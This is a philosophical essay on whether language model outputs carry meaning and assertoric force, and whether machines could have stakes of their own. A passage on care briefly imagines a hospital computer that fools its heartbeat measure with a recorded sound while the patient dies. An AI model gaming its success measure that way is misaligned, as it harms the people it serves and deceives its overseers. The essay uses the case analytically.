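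In a more realistic case, people survive but write only a small share of the text that models learn from. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that writers used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and for up to 24 per cent of the text of corporate press releases late that year. Suppose that each generation of models eventually learns from text that is 10 per cent human and 90 per cent the output of the previous generation. If we treat each word as a copy of one earlier word chosen at random, the chance that tracing it back *k* steps does not reach a human writer is 0.9^*k*. That is about 35 per cent after ten steps and half a per cent after fifty, so words still trace back to human writers, but through more steps than if people wrote most of the text.

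A small human share therefore doesn't by itself deprive the words of reference. Hardly anyone who has used the name "Aristotle" ever met him. But names might disappear or change their reference. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research showing that models trained indiscriminately on generated text lose the rarer parts of the original data, though keeping the human text and adding generated text to it can prevent this. Obscure names would probably be among the first to disappear. Other words could change their reference, as "Madagascar" did. If models started using "death cap" for a harmless mushroom and people copied them, the phrase might eventually refer to that mushroom.

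Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that generated text has no authority of its own over what words mean, and that it changes a community's usage only when people and institutions take it up. Foragers would have a strong reason to resist this change, because some of them would still be using older field guides, and confusing the two mushrooms could kill them. So having something to lose may help people keep words attached to the right things. But a person or machine in a laboratory could also detect the confusion by sequencing the mushrooms' DNA, without any risk of being poisoned.

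The history of words therefore gives the revised stakes argument only limited support. Most of the words we know began with living people, but it doesn't follow that they had to. In Kripke's account, somebody has to pick out a thing and give it a name. A defender of the argument would need premise 2 again to show that only a being with something to lose could do this.

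## Whether making a claim requires something to lose

The words "This mushroom is safe to eat" may keep their meaning when a language model generates them, but it doesn't follow that anyone has claimed that the mushroom is safe. Suppose a forager says, "If this mushroom is safe to eat, we'll have it for supper." The first half of her sentence has its usual meaning, but she hasn't claimed that the mushroom is safe. Frege used sentences like this to distinguish a sentence's content from its assertoric force, which it has only when a speaker puts the content forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes a similar observation by Charles Peirce, that people can affirm, deny or question the same proposition without changing it.

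The accountability version of the stakes argument is mainly about force. On this version, making a claim requires a speaker who has to answer for it, and a language model never has to answer for what it outputs.

### What a speaker takes on

Peirce thought that anyone who asserts something false without a good excuse becomes liable to penalties, if only moral ones. The philosopher William Alston similarly held that when a speaker asserts something, she knowingly exposes herself to blame if it is false.

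Robert Brandom's account gives more weight to reasons than to blame. On his account, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to defending it against legitimate challenges and entitles her hearers to assert whatever follows from it. If the forager says that a mushroom is a chanterelle, her companion is entitled to tell others that it is edible. If they ask how he knows, he can refer them to her, and she has to give a reason or withdraw the claim.

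Peter Pagin objects that a commitment isn't enough for an assertion. Suppose someone announces that she is hereby committing herself to the truth of the claim that black swans exist. She takes on the commitment but, Pagin thinks, doesn't assert that black swans exist. This objection is compatible with the stakes argument, which depends only on the premise that an assertion requires accountability.

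In a February 2026 essay, Roy takes a view closer to Peirce's than to Brandom's. Speech normally has consequences because a speaker's words can make her own future worse. With a language model, Roy writes, "the human stakes that ordinarily anchor speech have nowhere to attach" (quoted in MIT News).

### Speakers with nothing to lose

Suppose the forager is about to die from eating a death cap and tells her companion, "It was the white one." Her words can't make her future worse, but she is plainly making a claim. The same is true of someone who posts an anonymous warning online and never returns to the site, and of a dictator whom nobody dares to contradict.

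Roy could reply that these are unusual cases within a practice in which most speakers have something to lose. That may explain why we generally take speakers seriously, but it doesn't explain what makes the dying woman's words an assertion. A better reply is that a speaker is liable in the sense that her audience has a right to criticise her, even if they can't exercise it. If the dying woman lied about the mushroom, her companion could justly condemn her after her death. But then a speaker can make an assertion without having a future that can get worse, as long as it makes sense to criticise her.

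Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements that a speaker must meet to be able to assert. First, the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs this function. Second, other people must be able to sanction the speaker. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that this second requirement has three parts: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may satisfy the first two parts but none satisfies the third. Nothing can be bad for a system without interests, and they suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something.

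They defend the last part with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It responds to a loss of credibility, but it would be odd to say that it asserts what the temperature is, or that pressing the button punishes it. The example is persuasive about punishment but is weaker evidence about assertion. The thermometer also can't explain a reading or answer an objection to it, so its lack of interests may not be why it fails to assert anything.

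The requirement may also exclude small children. Williams and Bayne describe a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. Losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, yet she seems to be doing much the same thing as an older child who says she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and compare it to a child's first steps, which are not quite walking. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. If they are right, a system with nothing to lose can still have many of the features of an asserter.

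### The argument from respect

Another argument starts from what the participants in a conversation owe one another. Grice thought of conversation as a cooperative activity in which people try to be relevant, informative and truthful. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) calls the attitude behind this discursive respect. A speaker has it if she is disposed to give proper weight to what her hearer wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.

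1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models can't make assertions.

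The argument is compatible with the existence of liars, who misuse an ability to cooperate that they really have. It is also compatible with people learning from a model, perhaps as they learn the time from a clock. Almotahari uses "assertion" as a technical term for speech in which someone gives her word. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari answers that passengers learn from the two differently. If they discovered that the employee didn't care whether they reached the right gate, they would lose their usual reason to believe her, though they might still have evidence that her announcements were reliable.

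The claim that models can't have discursive respect is the hardest to establish, and Almotahari defends it indirectly. In a cooperative activity, someone who benefits from another participant's respect without returning it is "mooching". So if a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same. You owe someone an apology or an explanation if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari infers that chatbots don't have discursive respect for us. One possible explanation is that disrespect can harm a person, for example by making her feel small, but can't harm a present-day model.

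But perhaps we owe the chatbot nothing only because nothing we do can wrong it, even if it gives proper weight to what we want. Almotahari would reply that a disposition that creates no obligations is too different from respect to play the same role. In the argument, however, respect matters because it helps explain how hearers gain knowledge, and the speaker's disposition to get things right for them explains this. Whether they would owe her an apology for leaving early makes no difference to what they learn. So the argument may show that models don't give their word as people do, but it doesn't show that they lack whatever makes human speech informative.

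### From assertion to knowing what words mean

Almotahari goes on to question whether models know what sentences mean, relying on Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand what winning is. Similarly, understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true involves knowing how to guide one's assertions by the distinction between true and false. Almotahari argues that guiding assertions this way is an exercise of discursive respect, which models can't have. They therefore don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, and it is hard to see how they could know what a sentence means.

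A person can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. A violinist with an injured hand may still know how to play the Kreutzer Sonata. Almotahari replies that the violinist only needs an impediment removed, whereas a model needs to gain the kind of vulnerability that would oblige us to respect it.

This reply is the weakest part of the argument. A speaker's vulnerability gives other people a reason to treat her well, but it is unclear why it would help her understand truth. Suppose engineers changed a model so that rudeness hurt it, but left its way of answering questions unchanged. It would be strange if this brought the model any closer to knowing what "true" means. Dummett's comparison also counts against the reply, because a chess program chooses moves that improve its chances of winning without respecting its opponent. A model trained to answer correctly may likewise use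 the distinction between true and false without respecting anyone. Even if neither system understands anything, a lack of respect doesn't seem to be the reason.

Even if Almotahari is right about understanding, the model's sentences could still have their usual meaning, like Green's sentence in Swahili. Almotahari does, however, challenge Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a model's "Peano" may refer to Peano because the model belongs to a community of speakers. Almotahari objects that belonging to such a community enables one to speak cooperatively with its members, which models can't do. But on Almotahari's account, very young children don't take part in this kind of cooperative conversation either. If that excluded them from the community, it would be hard to explain how a toddler's "Grandma" refers to her grandmother.

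### Giving reasons and taking things back

Models come closer to meeting Brandom's standard, which requires a speaker to give reasons for a claim or withdraw it. Williams and Bayne note that advanced chatbots can defend and explain their answers, usually avoid blatant contradictions, and retract mistakes.

If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, the model apologises and corrects its answer. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, calls this norm-sensitivity. It differs from norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise a claim as her own commitment. If the user asks for the capital in a new conversation, the model may make the same mistake, and Leighton concludes that it never really revised its view.

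However, forgetting a correction isn't a good test of whether a speaker makes claims. A person with severe amnesia might repeat a mistake she had just withdrawn, and she would have asserted it both times. Leighton also considers models that remember earlier conversations, and argues that what matters is whether they treat their earlier outputs as binding. Doing so requires a speaker to be aware of herself as someone who makes claims. The objection is then mainly that models lack self-awareness, and it would apply even to a model with a great deal to lose.

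Memory matters more for promises than for assertions. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines an assistant that gives the wrong starting time for a film and then promises to be more careful in future. The philosopher John Searle held that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what she promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this condition to language-model agents, whose abilities depend on how developers deploy them. If the assistant carries nothing over to later conversations, it can't keep its promise. But a suitable memory could solve this problem even if the assistant still had nothing to lose. An assertion doesn't depend on the speaker's later actions in the same way, because it mainly commits her to something that is true or false whatever she does later.

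### Who answers for a chatbot

Perhaps people can make the assertion through the model. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where she speaks but he is responsible for what she says. The comparison suits a system that issues traffic fines for a police department that takes responsibility for them. It suits general chatbots less well. When a chatbot answers a question about a user's mushroom, the company that runs it usually has no opinion on the matter, and nobody there has read the reply.

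Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem with comparing a chatbot to a spokesperson. Someone who reads out another person's script isn't the one making the assertion, but a spokesperson who chooses her own words asserts something about what the person she represents believes. A chatbot's replies don't come from a script, so the comparison leaves open whether it can assert anything.

Löhr emphasises that speakers owe their commitments to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that friend to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. A company might compensate a user who ate a poisonous mushroom on a chatbot's advice without having made the claim itself, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for the dog's bite. Löhr thinks this leaves a gap in responsibility, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility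 that applies to them. Löhr finds the second option more attractive.

On either option, the user's complaint makes sense only if the output means something. She can object to "The movie starts at 8 pm" because the movie started at another time, and people need to know what a sentence means before they can ask anyone to defend it. Brandom would deny that meaning comes first, since he explains it by the role of sentences in giving and asking for reasons. His view may imply that English would mean nothing if nobody ever answered for what they said. But it doesn't follow that every use of an English sentence needs a speaker who can answer for it, which is what premise 5 of the stakes argument requires.

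### Leaving the work to the receiver

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete when the receiver understands, regardless of what the sender had in mind. Elena Esposito extended this idea to algorithms. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, combines their work with Brandom's, because Luhmann's theory doesn't explain why some interpretations are correct and others aren't. On the combined view, a model's reply can communicate something even though the model commits itself to nothing. People judge whether the reply is correct, and they alone are accountable for how they use it. Fenoglio argues that making models more capable won't change this, because being accountable is a position in a social practice, not an ability a test could detect. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

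Fenoglio therefore agrees with Roy about accountability but doesn't conclude that communication fails. Fenoglio also says that words acquire meaning only through people's interpretation. This is plausible if "interpretation" means a community's shared practice, but not if it means each reader's response. A user who misreads "unsafe" as "safe" has misunderstood the reply, which would have been a warning even if she had never read it.

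*Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer named Lee whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a language model had invented. Lee could have discovered this by looking for the case before she filed the brief, so the model's output already had content she could check. Filing the brief made her answerable for the claim, because lawyers have a duty to read and verify the cases they cite.

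Accountability of this kind affects how much we should trust a claim. Judges know that lawyers could lose their licences for inventing cases, and that this risk gives most lawyers a reason to check their citations. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so its users need other grounds for trust, such as its record of accuracy or a search that finds the cited case.

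## Whether a machine could have stakes of its own

Engineers might build a machine that, unlike a chatbot, has something to lose. If premise 2 of the stakes argument is true, such a machine could have states with content, unless there is some other reason why only living things can.

### Success and failure

Rosa Cao's 2024 talk *Does anything matter to an LLM?* doesn't give such a reason. Cao seems not to have published it as a paper, since her Stanford publication list doesn't include it. In the abstract on the AIH Lab website, she claims that meaning needs an agent that can succeed or fail, then asks whether models care about anything. She says that researchers who decode linguistic information from a model's activations are answering an easier question. The abstract doesn't mention life or bodies, so a machine with interests of its own would qualify.

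Cao's argument is weakest where it moves from saying that a system can succeed or fail to saying that it cares. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* describes a thin kind of normativity that applies to any system whose outputs someone can evaluate, and contrasts it with stronger kinds that involve accountability and justification. Cao needs a standard that belongs to the system itself. The thin kind is too weak, because even the coin detector in the vending machine can be wrong by its owner's standard, and requiring accountability would be too strong, because a forager alone in a forest still has beliefs.

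Caring would provide a standard for failure, but a selected function might too. A heart can fail to pump, even though it doesn't care whether it pumps. "Content in Simple Signalling Systems", a 2018 paper Cao co-wrote, defines a signal's content by how far different states of the world help to stabilise the way senders and receivers use the signal. By this definition, a signal can be false even if neither the sender nor the receiver cares about anything.

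### Whether training is enough

If a selected function is enough, a language model might get one from training. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training is a very fast form of evolution. The variation is the possible settings of a network's weights, the environment is a fixed archive of human writing, and the selection pressure is the need to predict that writing. They compare each adjustment of the weights to a small mutation, and human ratings during fine-tuning to sexual selection. A model "survives" if it predicts well and "dies" if it doesn't, though they say these words are only part of the analogy.

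The analogy between training and natural selection is loose. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, whereas the training algorithm calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error. Training also usually alters one network instead of choosing among many that reproduce. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro are wrong that models go through more generations of selection than the whole history of life. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, so its weights were adjusted roughly 100,000 times. Bacteria that divide once an hour go through that many generations in less than twelve years.

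| Process | What it selects | What persists | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | The lineage | The animal that dies or fails to breed |
| Learning in an animal | Ways of behaving | The animal | Mostly the animal, which gets hurt or goes hungry |
| Training a language model | Settings of the weights | The network, with new weights | Developers, who pay for more training |

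Training looks more like learning than like natural selection, because a single system persists and changes. But a child who touches a hot stove burns her hand, while a bad prediction only changes a network's weights slightly.

On historical theories of function, a state's function doesn't depend on who was harmed by lacking it. The state that makes a well-fed frog snap at a fly has its function because of what happened to other frogs. Training could likewise give a state in a network a function, even though no network ever suffered for lacking it.

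Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro nevertheless deny that language models have genuine intentionality. They argue that organisms developed intentions because intentions helped them survive, whereas a model has no purpose beyond predicting text. This argument repeats the redescription fallacy. Their better argument is that a model's environment contains only text, which is a reason to doubt that its states are about mushrooms, whether or not the model can die.

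### Machines built with needs

Some researchers want to build machines that can be harmed by their own errors. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent should have the overriding goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps the body's state within the limits it needs to survive. *Mind the matter* quotes their plan for robots with soft, fragile bodies: "we begin the design of these robots by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". Soft skin tears more easily than steel, so the robot has a reason to avoid sharp objects.

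In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a version of the idea in software. Their networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images, or items of clothing from a similar collection. Unusually, classifying an image could change the network's own learning rate, the number that determines how much each error changes the weights.

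A learning rate has to stay within limits. In the simplest case, a network has one weight, and its error is half the square of the weight's distance from the best value. Each adjustment multiplies that distance by |1 − *η*|, where *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is 0.5, the distance halves every time. If *η* is 0.01, halving it takes 69 adjustments. If *η* is 2.5, the distance grows by half each time, so the network gets steadily worse.

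Suppose such a network can accept or refuse each image, and that accepting a 3 raises its learning rate while accepting a 7 lowers it. When the rate is too low, the network needs 3s. If it mistakes a 7 for a 3, it learns even more slowly, so it needs to recognise digits correctly to go on learning well.

Man and colleagues tested their networks under concept shift, in which the correct labels change over time, so that images once labelled "3" might later be labelled "7". The homeostatic networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This shows that vulnerability can be useful, but not that anything matters to the network. An engineer could try to get the same advantage by programming the learning rate to rise whenever errors became more common. The networks' design is more relevant here than their performance, because a mistake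 about the outside world impairs the system that made it. A trained language model has nothing like this, because its weights stay the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

### Needs and simulated needs

A programmer can give a robot a number called "hunger" that rises every minute, and reward the robot for keeping it below 80. Man and colleagues criticise earlier homeostatic designs for adding variables from the outside in this way. *Self-Concern Across Scales* suggests that for a goal to be a system's own, it has to be a physical state that one can monitor, that the system depends on to keep functioning, and that the system tends to return to after a disturbance.

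The hunger number fails this test if the robot works equally well whatever the number is. Battery charge passes it if the robot goes to its charger when the charge is low. The learning rate is in between, because a network with a learning rate of zero can't learn but can still classify digits as well as before.

The programmer could add a line of code that deletes the robot's software when hunger reaches 100. The robot's functioning would then depend on the number, but its need to keep the number low would still seem artificial, because deleting the line would remove the need and leave everything else working. A bacterium's need for food can't be removed without changing the rest of the bacterium, because food supplies the energy and materials for the processes that search for it. By this standard, a robot has a real need for electricity but not for a low hunger number.

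In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that even a robot with a battery differs from us, because although someone could destroy it with an axe, it has no birth, growth and decline. He thinks a vulnerable machine could become conscious, though not in the way we are. A robot with a flat battery isn't dead, since it will work again once someone charges it, much as a tardigrade, a tiny animal, can dry out completely and revive when it gets wet. But if the robot's mistakes can leave it stranded without power, they still affect whether it goes on functioning.

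Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, also distinguishes real needs from simulated ones, using the familiar example of a simulated rainstorm that doesn't make the computer wet. Ishita accepts that some simulations are the real thing, since simulating 2 + 2 is calculating it, but thinks understanding is more like the rain and plausibly requires "ontic grounding". A system has ontic grounding when its states are so directly connected with its surroundings that errors in representation affect whether it persists or achieves its goals. A machine that had to manage its own energy to avoid shutdown would begin to meet this condition.

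This definition relies on errors in representation, which only a system that already represents things can make, so it can't explain what gives a state content. A system can also meet the definition without its survival being at stake. If a model writes a program that crashes, the error affects whether the model achieves its goal, even though the model has nothing to lose.

Ishita's evidence is that models without ontic grounding reason poorly about unfamiliar problems. Examples include the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned who Tom Cruise's mother is can't work out who her son is, and models' poor performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. These results date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 proofs of Valiant's conjecture are much stronger evidence on the other side, since the systems that found them had no stakes of their own.

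A simulated person might have needs that she doesn't know about. *Questioning Computationalism* describes a thought experiment in which aliens secretly make a perfect simulation of someone who is lying in bed and adjusting the blankets. The simulated person keeps adjusting her simulated blankets, unaware that she will cease to exist if the alien computer overheats. The thought experiment is meant to show that the temperature she cares about is no longer the one her survival depends on. The essay replies that someone could tell her about the danger.

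That reply seems right, and the example also creates a problem for the survival reading of premise 2. Before anyone tells her, none of her beliefs about the blankets affects whether the computer overheats. Yet those beliefs seem to be about something, even if only a simulated bed.

### Neurons that work for their food

For most of his career, Daniel Dennett defended the view that minds are a kind of computation. According to *Questioning Computationalism*, he partly changed his mind after reading *Incomplete Nature*, Terrence Deacon's book about how minds arise from living matter. In a talk, Dennett compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because every transistor gets power regardless of how useful it has been. He said a brain is more like a capitalist economy, because its neurons have to compete for energy. He suggested that this competition may be essential to intelligence.

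One reply is that software can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades. They generate many candidate solutions, discard the worst and make altered copies of the best. A defender of Dennett's suggestion could answer that the candidates don't need anything. The talk *Desire homuncularism* explains why the needs of the parts might matter. It likens a genuine mind to a volunteer club, whose goals come from its members' own motives and so change when members join or leave. A corporation, by contrast, still aims at profit when it replaces an employee.

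This may help to explain why a brain's goals belong to it, but not what the brain's thoughts are about. A neuron needs sugar and oxygen whether the forager is thinking about mushrooms or Napoleon, so the neuron's needs can't determine which she has in mind.

*Machine wanting* (2013) argues more generally that wants are physical things or events, which pure logic can't produce, so a machine of pure logic could never want anything. But a real computer is also a physical object, and calling what it does "logic" doesn't settle what its physical states are. The paper then looks for the physical structure that all goal-directed systems share, so it doesn't rule out a machine with that structure.

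### Whether engineers could build care

In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) says that present computers don't care about anything, but he expects people to invent "careputers" that do. He provisionally describes caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility even when one's goals or measurements turn out to be mistaken.

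Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would realise that the measurement had become useless and rush to help. The example shows why care matters, but not why content would depend on it, since the computer would need accurate information about what the detector responds to in order to fool it. People sometimes do something similar, such as turning up the car radio to drown out a worrying engine noise.

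Spivak's example of a possible careputer is an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. The servers' decline would have to bother the AI, not just be tracked by it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. Spivak doesn't know how to build such an AI, but he thinks evolution produced this arrangement in animals. He calls our bodies "an active record of who died and who thrived", because organisms whose signals were misleading or easy to ignore didn't last.

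If he is right about animals, engineers might produce care by selection, keeping the versions of an AI that detected and repaired faults. But this selection would also give the AI's internal states the function of tracking faults. On the historical theories, those states would then have content whether or not the AI had come to care about its servers. Caring would explain why the AI acted on the information, not what the information was about.

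### History and present risk

A history of selection and a present risk to survival often go together, but they don't have to. Swampman, an imagined accidental replica of Donald Davidson, could die but has no history of selection.

| | Its errors can end its existence | Its errors can't end its existence |
|---|---|---|
| **Its states have a history of selection** | An animal; a homeostatic robot that has learned to keep itself charged | A trained language model |
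| **Its states have no such history** | Swampman, when he first appears | An accidental duplicate of a trained language model |

The robot's position is the least certain. If engineers wrote all its rules by hand, its functions would come from their intentions, and it would belong beside Swampman until it learned something for itself. If a flat battery only interrupts the robot's existence rather than ending it, the robot may belong on the right of the table.

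The main theories give these verdicts on whether each system has states with content of their own:

| What content requires | Animal | Swampman | Language model | Robot that has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history of selection | Yes | No | Yes, if training is the right kind of selection | Yes, on the same condition |
| A present risk to survival | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if running out of power counts |
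| Both | Yes | No | No | Yes, on both conditions |

A "yes" means only that a system meets that requirement, and each theory has other requirements too. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as the right kind of selection, while Cojocariu objects that training depends on human raters. Caring has no row because people disagree about what it is. If content consists in relations among a system's states, both tables are irrelevant, and Swampman and an accidental duplicate of a language model could also have content.

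In the first table, Swampman has present risk but no history of selection, and the language model has the reverse if training counts as selection. A theory that requires only one of these conditions therefore can't credit both with content. Many people feel sure that Swampman thinks and that language models don't. They can defend both judgments by requiring present risk instead of history, but they then have to explain what Swampman's thoughts are about without appealing to what his brain states evolved or learned to do. Requiring both conditions excludes language models, but it also denies content to Swampman. It is also unclear what risk adds if a history of selection already determines when a state is wrong.

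None of these requirements excludes machines in principle. Some enactivists would say that the robot still lacks genuine needs because it doesn't produce its own parts. On that view, a machine that grew and repaired its own body could have such needs.

### Agents with memory and lasting tasks

Language agents are a more immediate possibility than robots with soft bodies. Developers combine a language model with a program that stores the agent's goals, plans and observations in files, which the model reads to decide what to do next. In 2026 such agents can continue a task over many sessions, and a timer can start each session without a user present.

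*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on almost all of the theories it considers, language agents can have beliefs and desires. According to dispositionalism, for example, wanting something largely means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If an agent's file tells it to keep a website online, and it checks the logs, restarts the server and deletes old files when the disk is full, it seems to have the right dispositions. A stricter version of the theory also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences, and it is much less clear that an agent has those.

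If desires of this kind are enough for something to matter, a language agent could satisfy Cao's slogan without being able to die. The desire could be the agent's own even if someone else wrote it into the file, since people also get many of their goals from others. Spivak points out that children gradually take over from their parents the job of caring for themselves. The desire's owner depends on whether the agent has taken over the goal in a similar way.

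Spivak thinks that present models don't have stakes of their own. In his experience, models in 2026 do poor work unless he keeps checking on them. If he gives up on a session, he later finds himself thinking about the unfinished project, but the computer returns to it only when he asks. An agent with a timer does return without being asked, but an alarm clock also goes off without being asked, and it would do so even if the project no longer existed.

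A better test would separate the thing an agent is supposed to look after from the measurement of it. Researchers could give an agent a website and a monitor that always reports that the site is working, then break the site so that the only sign of trouble is complaints from visitors. An agent trying to keep the site working should investigate the complaints and stop trusting the monitor, while one trying only to get good reports from the monitor has no reason to act. The agent's response would be good evidence about its goal, though it wouldn't show whether the failure bothered the agent.

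Developers could also give an agent something like survival stakes by making it pay for its computing from its earnings and deleting its files if the money ran out. It would be hard to say what had ceased to exist, since the same language model would still be answering other people's questions and a copy of the files could restore the agent. A defender of the stakes argument might say that an agent with a backup has nothing real to lose. But if doctors could restore the forager from a copy made the night before, her belief that a death cap was safe to eat would still be about the mushroom and still be false, even though eating it would no longer kill her permanently.
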